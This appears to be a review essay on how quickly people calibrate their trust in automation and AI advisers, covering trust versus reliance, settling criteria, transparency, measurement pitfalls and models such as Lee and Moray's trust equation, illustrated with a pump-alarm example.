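# How quickly people calibrate their trust in automation, and whether transparency speeds this up

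## What does it mean for trust in automation to be calibrated, and to settle?

Automation such as an autopilot, a warning system, a chemical plant controller, adaptive cruise control or an AI adviser doesn't work perfectly, so the people who use it have to judge how far to depend on it. They revise that judgement as they watch it succeed and fail, which human-factors researchers call trust calibration. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) traces the idea to Muir, who argued in 1987 that the person in charge has to learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly.

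Three separate questions arise when people learn how much to trust automation: how long the learning takes, whether they end at the right level of trust, and whether they learn faster when they can see how the machine works. Keeping these questions distinct requires some careful wording.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Suppose an operator monitors a pump using an alarm. Every hour a sensor takes a reading, and a light turns red for a fault or green for no fault. The light is right on 80 out of 100 readings, so its reliability is 80%. The operator looks at the light, decides whether to stop the pump, and learns from a log at the end of the hour whether there was a fault. Each such round is a trial, and the information about whether the light was right is outcome feedback. Reliance is the operator's behavior, meaning whether they act on the light or override it.

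Most researchers in the field use Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter, because an operator who could open the pump every hour without any drawback would not need to trust the light.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, but factors other than trust also affect whether an operator relies on the machine. The operator may be too busy to act on the light, or feel confident enough to judge the pump by its sound. Lee and See report that operators tend to favour manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low.

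Even when nothing prevents operators from acting on their trust, their trust rating need not equal the percentage of trials on which they rely on the automation. Suppose the operator rates the light at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, which matches its reliability, and has nothing else to go on. Following the light every time gives the right answer on 80% of trials, while following it on a random 80% of trials and doing the opposite on the rest is right on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So an operator with perfectly calibrated trust has good reason to rely on the light every time.

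Trust can be too high or too low for a system's reliability, and both cause problems. An operator who treats the light as almost infallible overtrusts it. This can lead to misuse, which means relying on automation when that isn't warranted. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An operator who treats the light as little better than a coin toss undertrusts it (Lee and See call this "distrust"). This can lead to disuse, which means rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

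### Two kinds of calibration

Calibrated trust matches what the automation can do. This can mean that a person's trust is at the right level overall, or that it is higher when the automation is right and lower when it is wrong. Lee and See use "calibration" only for the match between trust and capability, and add two further terms. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability correspond to small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the automation (functional specificity) or to its capability at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

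Suppose the alarm's sensor works well in dry air but badly in steam, and steam fills the pump room during a third of the readings. Three operators might rate their trust as follows.

| | Dry air (two thirds of trials) | Steam (one third of trials) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the light is right | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Trust of an operator who ignores the steam | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Trust of an operator who notices the steam but is too wary | 70 | 25 | 55 |
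| Trust of an operator who is calibrated in both senses | 95 | 50 | 80 |

The operator who ignores the steam has the right level of trust on average but the wrong level in each case, slightly too low in dry air and far too high in steam. The wary operator's average is far off, but knowing when to be careful may be more useful than having the right average. Suppose that inspecting the pump by hand gives the right answer 70% of the time, whatever the air is like. Always following the light is right 80% of the time, while following it in dry air and inspecting by hand in steam is right about 87% of the time. Lee and See make the more general point that a person with appropriate trust and an imperfect machine can together outperform either one alone.

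Writers do not always make clear which sense they mean. Cancro and colleagues, for instance, define trust calibration as deciding case by case whether to accept an aid's output, which is closer to what Lee and See call resolution and specificity than to what Lee and See call calibration. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) observe in *Trust in automated vehicles* that a driver's trust may be well calibrated in some situations and poorly calibrated in others, especially those new to the driver. They would therefore measure experience by the number of different situations a driver has met rather than by hours or kilometres.

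### Where trust starts, and when it has settled

People already have some level of trust in automation before the first trial. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in automation*, examined 127 studies from 101 papers and sorted the variation in trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned. Later writers have ordered the layers by when they form. Dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, comes first. Next comes initial learned trust, which the operator forms about a particular alarm from the manual, the manufacturer's reputation or a colleague's complaints. Dynamic learned trust then develops through experience during the trials. Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, had a humanoid household robot approach participants twice and asked about their trust during the experiment. The results favoured treating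 the three kinds of trust as distinct but connected.

Situational trust, which is trust in a given moment, is harder to place in this sequence. It varies with things like workload, weather and the person's self-confidence. Walker and colleagues complain that the model doesn't clearly separate situational from learned trust, and that researchers have confused the literature by using the terms interchangeably. For example, an operator who trusts the alarm light less in steam is showing situational trust, but learned to do so from earlier trials. Walker and colleagues prefer a simpler division between the expectations a person has before use and the calibration that takes place during use. Those expectations, and how firmly the person holds them, make up the prior.

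According to Kraus et al. (2019) in *The more you know*, trust is vague during the first trials and changes easily with each new piece of information, then stabilises with use. Trust has settled when it no longer changes much from one trial to the next, whether or not it matches the automation's reliability. The settling time is the number of trials before trust enters a stated band around its final level and stays there.

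Lee and See's account of how trust moves helps to show why that matters. They describe trust as changing with inertia, in a way that a first-order differential equation can capture. In its simplest form this is

dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

where T is present trust, T* is the level it is heading for and τ is the time constant, which sets the speed. After a time τ, trust has covered about 63% of the distance to T*, and after three times as long about 95%. Take an operator who starts at 50 and is heading for 80, with a time constant of ten trials. Trust will stand near 69 after ten trials and near 78 or 79 after thirty. An operator heading for 60 with the same time constant settles just as fast, and settles 20 points too low. The speed and the destination are separate quantities, and a study can measure one without learning anything about the other.

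Trust might also settle at the wrong level. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop in which people tend not to use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has little chance to grow. This problem is worse with an automatic controller, because people can see what it can do only while it is in control, than with the pump operator's light, which the operator can watch without obeying.

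Walker and colleagues describe a study of adaptive cruise control in which drivers' trust settled without becoming fully calibrated. Fifteen drivers who had never used the system read the relevant part of the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. But they tended to forget limitations they had read about and never met on the road. Their trust may well have suited that route, but it could have been too high for a road where those limitations mattered.

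Trust can also be calibrated on average without settling. The pump operator's trust might drop to 65 after a wrong reading, climb to 95 after a run of right ones, and average 80 over the month. Averages over people can mislead in a similar way. If half of a group settles at 60 and the other half at 100, the group mean is 80 but nobody is calibrated. The operator in the table who is calibrated in both senses moves between 95 and 50 as the steam comes and goes. On a simple plot of trust against time, this operator's trust would seem not to have settled, although the operator has nothing left to learn. Whether trust has settled is therefore a meaningful question only for a given kind of case.

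Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) note in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that most studies gave participants a questionnaire only once, at the end of the experiment. Much of the older evidence therefore shows how much participants trusted the automation at that point, but not whether their trust was still changing.

### What counts as transparency

Transparency, in the broad sense, is information about an aid's abilities, limits, reasoning or certainty that people receive before or during use. Some definitions are narrower. Kraus et al. cite Seong and Bisantz, who define transparency as the extent to which people have access to an automated system's inner processes and decisions, and Chen and colleagues, whose definition also includes the system's performance and future actions. A label stating an alarm's success rate would hardly count under Seong and Bisantz's definition, since it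 doesn't show how the alarm works.

Experiments often use four forms of transparency. Advance information might be a note, read before the operator's first shift, that steam disturbs the sensor. Displayed certainty might be a percentage beside each red or green light on the alarm. An explanation gives the reasons for a particular output, such as the rise in vibration and temperature behind a red light. Stated accuracy might be a label showing that the light has been right on 80 of the last 100 readings.

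Stated accuracy can set a newcomer's trust at the right overall level straight away, but it does little to help them distinguish good readings from bad ones. Cancro and colleagues point out that knowing an aid was 99% accurate in testing does not help anyone tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred that is wrong, or whether it even resembles the test cases. The note about steam, displayed certainty and explanations might improve trust case by case, provided that the certainty really is lower when the light is wrong and that the operator can understand the reasons.

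Inconsistent labels can also make studies hard to compare. Cancro and colleagues compare two well-known papers that both studied "confidence" information, which meant past performance in one and how closely the present case resembled the system's training data in the other. The two papers' results therefore come from different treatments.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, so a rise in trust after a company adds a display is not necessarily an improvement. The note about steam could lower the operator's trust on the first day, lessen the drop after a wrong reading in steam, or reduce the number of trials before trust settles. Finding one of these effects in an experiment does not establish the others.

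### The objection that studies confuse trust with reliance

Much of the research on AI advice treats calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as the same thing. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that the two are conceptually distinct but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by how often users agree with an AI system's predictions and follow them. Researchers typically vary the system's trustworthiness and check whether reliance changes with it.

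In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) analysed 65 papers and noted that researchers often use "appropriate trust", "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. One definition they collected measures appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which participants followed the model when it was right and did not when it was wrong, which amounts to the accuracy of their final decisions. The pump operator could score well on that measure by inspecting the pump expertly without ever looking at the light.

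People often agree with advice because they had already reached the same conclusion, so agreement is a poor measure of reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which they define as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Someone may trust a system very little and still have to use it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

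Benk and Sokol go further and argue that calibration requires a known right answer, a stable standard to judge the system by and a fixed set of options. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly picks the shorter one, but a storm breaks, the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt. Whether the hiker's trust was well calibrated seems beside the point. This is a serious problem for research on open-ended advice, where people may not know what they want until they have thought it through, and the AI may change their minds about it. It is a much smaller problem for research on alarms, where a pump either has a fault or does not. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but object to using it as a general-purpose idea.

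Trust, measured by questionnaire, and reliance, measured by how often people accept an aid's advice, can settle at different times. An operator with no other information to go on will follow the aid from the start, so reliance would appear settled at once even if the operator's trust ratings were still rising. Trust can also settle without being calibrated. If every participant uses an aid that is right 80% of the time and their trust settles at 80 out of 100, it may be calibrated, or people may tend to settle there with any aid that mostly works. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to give other participants a more or less reliable aid and see whether their trust settles at a different level.

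## How can the time until trust settles be measured?

To measure how long trust takes to settle, a researcher needs a record of trust during use and a rule for deciding when it has stopped changing. Both choices affect the result. For example, an operator's trust in an alarm light might seem to settle after 11 trials under one rule and after 35 under another.

### Ratings at the end and ratings during use

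The easiest measure to collect is a questionnaire at the end of the session, but a single end rating can't determine both the final level of trust and the time constant. Suppose the pump operator rates their trust in the light at 50 before the first trial and at 70 after the twentieth. Trust may have settled at 70 well before the twentieth trial, or it may still be rising toward 80 with a time constant of about 18 trials, or toward 90 with a time constant of about 29.

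Ratings given after a run also depend on what people remember. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, found that these ratings did not show the trust people had lost when a robot became less reliable early in the run. They also warn that the first and last events of a run can influence such ratings too much.

Researchers can ask participants to rate their trust after every trial, usually with a single question, since a long questionnaire would keep interrupting the task. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (2023), Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed 96 studies and considered improvised one-question ratings less reliable than validated scales. Researchers often defended these ratings as less intrusive.

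The way people enter a rating can change the shape of the recorded trust curve. In an experiment in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), participants reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each rise or fall moved the recorded value by five percentage points. The simulation paused for a report after 45 seconds without one. Someone who reported only at these pauses would need at least four and a half minutes to get from 50 to 80, even if their trust had risen suddenly.

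In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people watched a simulated robot pick up and place objects and could move a trust slider whenever they liked. The timing of the ratings helps show which events prompted them. However, when a participant stops moving the slider, their trust may have settled or they may just have stopped reporting changes.

### Reliance as a record of trust

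Reliance is convenient to measure because people reveal it by doing the task. But as *Do I Trust a Machine?* points out, a single trial gives only a yes or a no, so researchers have to average over several trials. If an operator follows the light at a steady rate of 80%, the share measured in each block of ten trials will still vary with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Blocks of 40 trials halve that noise, but they can't show a change within the first 40 trials, when all of the learning may take place.

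Tasks that people can share with a machine give a finer measure. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which a person and a robot sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt, described in *Quantifying Calibration*. The person can change the robot's share of the work at any moment, and the belt stops every 20 pieces so the person can answer a question about trust. The robot sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, depending on the round, so the experimenters can see whether people end up delegating more to a more capable robot.

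When automation gives advice, it helps to have people decide once before seeing it and again afterwards, because this separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a sequence of steps rather than showing the advice from the outset. The method leaves fewer useful trials, since advice can only change someone's mind when it differs from their first decision. If the operator's first decision matches the light on 70% of readings, a session of 40 trials contains only 12 in which the operator has to choose between their own judgment and the light.

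Raees and Papangelis also found three competing views of appropriate reliance in these studies and no agreement on how to score it, which makes settling times hard to compare. The share of advice that people accept might level off while their ability to tell good advice from bad is still improving, so researchers who score reliance differently could report different settling times for the same people.

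Reliance can also change without a matching change in trust. Desai and colleagues found that feedback about a robot's confidence changed how people divided control, independently of their trust. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people decide whether to let a simulated drone act alone or give up points to steer it themselves. Overall trust was not enough to predict what people did on new tasks, because their beliefs about the drone's abilities and how much risk it would take also mattered. A reliance curve is therefore useful alongside a trust curve but is a poor substitute for it.

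### The area under the trust curve

One way to summarise a series of ratings is the area under the trust curve, which adds up trust over the whole session. Xie and colleagues credit this measure to Desai's 2012 doctoral thesis, which summed yes-or-no reports of trust. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (2017), Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues proposed dividing the area by the length of the interaction to get an average. They found that this average captured trust over the whole experience better than a rating at the end.

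An operator's average rating is a poor measure of how quickly trust settles. An operator who rates the light at 70 on all 40 trials has an average of 70, and so does one who rates it at 50 for the first 20 trials and at 90 for the last 20.

Yang and colleagues also report that trust over the whole experience eventually stabilises. This may not mean that trust itself has settled, because any running average becomes steadier as it gets longer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the hundredth rating can shift the average of all ratings so far by at most one point, even if trust is still swinging widely.

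Researchers can measure speed using the area between the trust curve and its final level. If trust approaches that level exponentially, the area equals the starting gap multiplied by the time constant. For example, if an operator's trust starts at 50 and approaches 80 with a time constant of ten trials, the area is 300, and dividing it by the starting gap of 30 gives ten trials. This calculation requires knowing the final level, so the session must run until trust stops changing.

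### Three criteria for "settled"

The simplest criterion is that the trust curve looks flat. A researcher might judge this by eye or require that trust change by less than a point per trial. Trust could also count as settled once its gap from the final level has shrunk to a stated fraction of the starting gap, such as a tenth, or once it stays within a fixed band, such as five points either side of the final level.

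These criteria can rank the same two groups in opposite orders. Suppose one group of operators uses the plain alarm light, while another first reads a label stating its accuracy. Both groups' trust ends at 80. The group that reads the label starts closer to 80 but then learns more slowly, perhaps because its members pay less attention to the outcomes.

| | No label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Starting trust | 40 | 70 |
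| Final trust | 80 | 80 |
| Time constant | 10 trials | 15 trials |
| First trial on which trust rises by less than one point | 15 | 1 |
| Trials until the gap is a tenth of its starting size | 24 | 35 |
| Trials until trust is within five points of its final level | 21 | 11 |

The label appears to speed up settling by the flat-curve and fixed-band criteria, but to slow it down by the fractional criterion. For an exponential curve, the fractional criterion depends only on the time constant, so it measures how fast people learn from experience. The fixed-band criterion also depends on how far their initial trust is from its final level. It is a reasonable choice for a plant manager who wants new operators to reach a steady level of trust soon, but testing whether the label makes people learn faster from each trial requires the fractional criterion.

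The fractional criterion becomes useless when people start near their final level. If the starting gap is two points, a tenth of it is a fifth of a point, which is finer than anyone reports. The fixed band can fail when the automation keeps making errors. Suppose every wrong reading lowers an operator's rating by 12 points and the next few right ones restore it. The rating will never stay inside a band ten points wide, even if the operator has nothing left to learn. A display that halved the drop would keep the rating inside the band, and the researcher might conclude that the display had sped up learning when it had only reduced the reaction to failures.

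### What distorts the estimate

Many sessions end before trust levels off. If operators' trust starts at 40 and rises toward 80 with a time constant of 30 trials, it takes 63 trials to come within five points of 80. If the experiment stops after 40 trials, trust is at about 69, and a researcher who takes that as the final level will conclude that trust settled after 29 trials. The error is largest for the slowest learners, so a short experiment can hide the difference in speed it was meant to find. Goroza and colleagues are considering two approaches for their sorting game. They may assume that reliance converges by the end of a round, as it did in some pilot trials, or use all the values over the round.

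Averaging across people can make sudden changes look gradual. For example, ten operators might each rate the light at 50 until some reading convinces them, and at 80 from then on. If the first changes after one trial, the second after two, and so on up to ten, the group's mean rises by three points a trial and comes within five points of 80 after nine trials. Yet each operator changed all at once, and half had settled by the fifth trial. Researchers can avoid this mistake by working out each person's settling time and then taking the median.

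Rating scales also have a maximum. An operator who gives the light 95 after a few good readings has almost no room to report further growth in trust, so the ratings level off even if trust is still growing. This is a particular problem when transparency raises trust at the start, because the group with the more transparent display will reach the top of the scale sooner and seem to have settled faster.

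The measured time also depends on the unit. Forty trials fill a working week if a reading comes every hour, but take ten minutes in a laboratory that runs a trial every 15 seconds. Learning can also be measured by the number of failures operators see. If they need to see eight failures before they know what to expect, they will need about 40 trials with a light that is right 80% of the time and 160 with one that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate light then takes four times as long to learn when measured in trials, but the same when measured in failures. Walker and colleagues prefer to count the different situations a driver has met, which would give another result.

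### Why a flat report may not mean settled trust

All these criteria assume that a rating changes when trust does, but Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) give reason to doubt this in *The Belief Update Gate*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for three tasks: grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. Each person did ten trials per task (7,200 trials in all). On every trial, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. That rating is closer to perceived reliability than to trust in Lee and See's sense, but the problem applies to ratings of both.

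On 67.3% of trials the rating did not change at all, and on 76.4% it changed by less than five points. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule. This learner starts with an expected accuracy p₀, held as firmly as if it rested on S earlier trials. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the learner expects the AI to be right with probability

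(S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

A slope of 1 would mean that people's ratings changed, on average, as much as the ideal learner's. Biswas and colleagues found a slope of 0.494 across all the trials they could compare with this benchmark, but 0.949 across only those on which the rating changed. The overall slope, which suggests that people learn from feedback at about half the ideal rate, therefore combines many ratings that didn't change with a smaller number that changed about as much as the ideal learner's.

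Rounding can produce the higher slope, so the slope doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners whenever they learn. Biswas and colleagues treat it only as a description. Suppose someone's belief rises by two points on every trial, but they answer in multiples of ten. They will repeat the same rating on four trials out of five and then raise it by ten points, five times as much as their belief rose on that trial.

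The ideal learner's changes in expectation are small enough to be lost in rounding. With an expected accuracy of 60% and S equal to 10, the value Biswas and colleagues used where they could not estimate S, one right answer raises the expectation by less than four percentage points. By the tenth trial, a right answer would add only about two. An attentive person who rounds answers to the nearest five or ten would leave many such changes unreported.

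People may also report a change only once it seems large enough to matter, grow tired of answering, or reach the top of the scale and be unable to report a further increase. They changed their ratings on about 37% of the first three trials in a task and on 29% to 33% of later ones. Either settling trust or boredom could explain that decline.

A trust rating that stays constant can also be wrong. Some participants never changed their rating within a task over all 30 trials, even though the feedback they saw differed from their expectations about as much as it did for everyone else. Their ratings stayed about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, while participants who changed their rating at least once ended about 21 points away. Under the flat-curve and fixed-band criteria, those who never changed their rating count as settled from the first trial, so a group with more of them would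 seem to settle faster but would be worse calibrated.

Ten trials are also too few to tell these explanations apart for any one person. Biswas and colleagues simulated ratings from known patterns of learning and checked whether their analysis could identify the right pattern. It succeeded 60% of the time for ratings that never change, but no more than 16% of the time for several of the subtler patterns.

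### Comparing trust with performance

Measuring when trust settles does not show whether it has settled at the right level. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that weak measures of how well trust matches the automation's capability often limit what calibration studies can show.

The surveyed studies most often checked whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Operators pass this test if they give an average trust rating of 85 to a light that is right 90% of the time and 75 to one that is right 60% of the time, although they may trust the worse light far too much. Other studies correlated trust with reliability, which has a similar weakness. Ratings of 40, 50 and 60 for lights that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time correlate perfectly with reliability but might all be too low.

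Another 18 papers compared people's reliance with the best possible reliance. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could hand some of them to an automated aid. The researchers calculated the ideal amount of delegation from the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, so they could label people as relying too much or too little. However, Wischnewski and colleagues note that someone might delegate more just to save effort.

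Their deeper objection is that trust and capability are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Someone who rates their trust at 80 may not mean that the aid is right 80% of the time. Asking people to estimate the aid's success rate avoids this problem, but it measures a belief about reliability instead of trust.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, try to track how well people's trust matches a system's trustworthiness while they use it. Their testbed is a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. At each step it scores the person's trust and the system's trustworthiness between 0 and 1, and subtracts the second score from the first. If the difference exceeds a threshold in either direction, the software classes the person as trusting too much or too little, shows a warning and prompts the language model to respond.

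This gives a continuous record of calibration, but both numbers are rough estimates. The person's score gives about 85% of its weight to whether they accepted the chatbot's outputs and the rest to their ratings, so it mostly measures reliance. The system's score starts from a general benchmark and then depends on an observer's judgements of events in the conversation. The gap can therefore close because the person's trust changed or because the observer's notes changed the system's score. Ding and colleagues found that corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of excessive trust where the testbed recorded any. The 15 sessions contained 144 steps, an average of fewer than ten each, so the study is a trial of the instrument, and its sessions are too short to show when trust settles.

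### A direct test

To test whether transparency helps trust settle faster, researchers would randomly assign people to use either a transparent or a non-transparent version of the same aid. Each person can use only one version, because someone who has learned how the aid behaves can't unlearn it. Some participants in each condition would use a less reliable aid, to show whether trust settles at a level that matches the aid's reliability. At each level of reliability, everyone would see the same successes and failures in the same order, so that the effect of an unlucky early failure could not be mistaken for an effect of transparency.

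Participants would rate their trust after seeing any advance information but before the first trial, and again after every outcome. On each trial they would make their own judgement, see the aid's, and then make a final decision. They would also estimate the aid's success rate separately from rating their trust. Paying them for accurate estimates would give them a reason to report small changes.

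The researchers would choose the settling criteria before collecting data, ideally one fractional criterion and one band wide enough to contain an ordinary reaction to a failure. They would report the final level of trust, the drop after each failure and the settling time separately. They would keep people who had not settled by the end in the analysis as unsettled, since leaving them out would remove the slowest learners. Survival analysis can handle these cases, just as it handles patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends.

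The sessions would have to be long. If the time constant is 30 trials, 5% of the starting gap remains after 90 trials, and the researchers would need more trials to confirm that the curve had levelled off. If the aid's reliability depends on conditions, trust has to settle in each condition. For example, if there is steam in the pump room during a third of the readings, it would take 270 trials in total to get 90 in steam.

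## How do successes and failures move trust, and why do the movements shrink?

Much of what researchers know about how single events move trust goes back to an experiment Lee and Moray published in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes how participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

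Lee and Moray fitted an equation in which trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, on how well the plant performed and on whether there was a fault. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the equation for military pilots. With the brackets multiplied out, the original that they reproduce is

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

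where T is trust on the ten-point scale and P is performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, which runs from 1 for a 15% error to 4 for a 35% error and is zero when nothing goes wrong.

According to this equation, a single fault of the largest size lowers trust by about three points on the trial where it happens. One trial later, trust is only half a point lower than it would have been without the fault, and two trials later it is 0.3 points lower. A fault may also reduce the plant's output, and a ten-point fall in performance would immediately lower trust by another 0.6 points. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis on the same kind of simulated plant, also found that faults affected trust over several trials.

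The equation includes terms from only one trial back. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Earlier trials still affect predicted trust, because the previous level of trust already reflects them. In each trial, 57% of that level carries over, so about 3% of an initial difference in trust remains after six trials.

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that Lee and Moray's model does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of the factors it uses, and that the model is hard to apply outside the original experiment. The model also gives a fault the same effect on the sixtieth trial as on the first, so it can describe trust returning to its usual level after a fault, but not people reacting less to faults as they gain experience.

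### Forty trials with an unreliable aid

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults, so their results provide little evidence about people who see an aid fail regularly. The experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* gave 75 people an aid that was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, so it failed up to 12 times in 40 trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. On each trial, they then had to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. They answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether that answer was right. Then they rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

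Participants answered before and after seeing the recommendation, so the researchers could separate the aid's success from the participant's own ability and from the final result.

| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
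| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong recommendations moved trust two to three times as far as right ones in otherwise matching situations. Trust also depended on whether the participant's final answer was right. When participants started with the right answer and the aid contradicted it, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own. The researchers call this outcome bias, since the aid made the same mistake in both cases. However, participants chose whether to follow the aid. Those who kept their answer may have suspected that the aid was wrong, and a failure they partly expected would give them less reason to lower their trust.

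A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant had first answered wrongly (1.9 points) than when they had answered correctly (1.2 points). A wrong recommendation seemed to lower trust more when the participant had known the answer, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers call these differences a contrast effect and count it among the biases that make trust less than fully rational. That seems too harsh if trust is the attitude that an aid will help someone reach a goal. An aid that is right only when its user is also right doesn't help, however accurate it is, so it makes sense to trust an aid more when it corrects a mistake.

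After 40 trials, average trust was 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for the one that was right 80% of the time, and 81.6 for the one that was right 90% of the time. But the researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the size of individual changes in trust. They conclude that the final levels differed because the less reliable aids failed more often and the drops in trust added up.

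Trust can't keep moving in steps of constant size for long, though. Suppose every right recommendation raised trust by 1.5 points and every wrong one lowered it by 4.5, close to the averages in the experiment. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, trust would rise by 0.9 points per trial on average, or 90 points over 100 trials, so anyone who didn't start near zero would reach the top of the scale. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, trust would keep drifting down. For trust to settle between the two ends of the scale, the size of the steps has to depend on how much trust a person already has or how much they have already seen of the aid.

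### Why failures move trust more

Other experiments also found that failures have larger effects than successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites work by Manzey and colleagues in which participants saw about 20 successes and one or two failures, and their trust dropped sharply after the failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants' trust in a robot that delivered building materials rose from 65.3 before they worked with it to 76.5 after a success, and dropped to 57.0 after a failure. The robot displayed a happy face after the success, which may explain some of the increase.

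When trust is high, it has more room to fall than to rise, so a larger movement after a failure does not show that people give failures too much weight. Suppose an operator's trust in the alarm light is at 80 out of 100. The operator treats right and wrong readings alike, so trust moves a tenth of the way toward 100 after each right reading and a tenth of the way toward 0 after each wrong one. The next reading adds two points if it is right and takes away eight if it is wrong.

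When an aid is right more often than wrong, each failure has to move trust more than each success does, or trust could never settle. If the light is right on four readings out of five, trust rises four times for every fall, so the movements cancel out only if each fall is four times as large as each rise. For a light that is right 90% of the time, each fall has to be nine times as large. The falls in the picture experiment were roughly three times as large as the rises, which is no more than someone who weighs successes and failures equally might show. To find out whether people give failures extra weight, researchers need to compare them with a model of someone who weighs both equally.

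Successes can change trust more than failures do when an AI understates its confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied how people learn from an AI that states its confidence in each answer, and estimated learning rates, which measure how strongly an outcome changes people's baseline trust. When the AI was underconfident, the rate was 0.51 after a right answer and only 0.14 after a wrong one. When it was overconfident, the rate was 0.29 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. The researchers attribute this to people learning most from the outcomes that best reveal what is wrong with the AI's confidence: high-confidence errors when it is overconfident, and low-confidence correct answers when it is underconfident.

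### The first-order model

One explanation for why the movements shrink is that trust is approaching a final level and has less and less distance left to cover. In the first-order model, the gap between trust and its final level shrinks by a constant factor a on every trial:

T(n) − T* = aⁿ (T(0) − T*)

Here T(0) is trust before the first trial, T(n) is trust after n trials and T* is the final level. This is the trial-by-trial version of the differential equation in Lee and See's account, with a = e^(−1/τ). If a is 0.9, the time constant τ is about 9.5 trials.

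If an operator's trust starts at 40 and is heading for 80 with a = 0.9, the first trial closes a tenth of the 40-point gap, raising trust by four points. The second trial closes a tenth of the remaining 36 points, raising trust by 3.6. The gap falls below 10% of its starting size after 22 trials and below 5% after 29. Halving the gap takes about seven trials, whatever its size.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) reports that the 2017 drone study by Yang and colleagues found that a first-order system could describe how the average person's trust settled. But Yang and colleagues modelled the running average of trust, which steadies over time anyway, so their result gives only limited support to a first-order model of trust after each trial.

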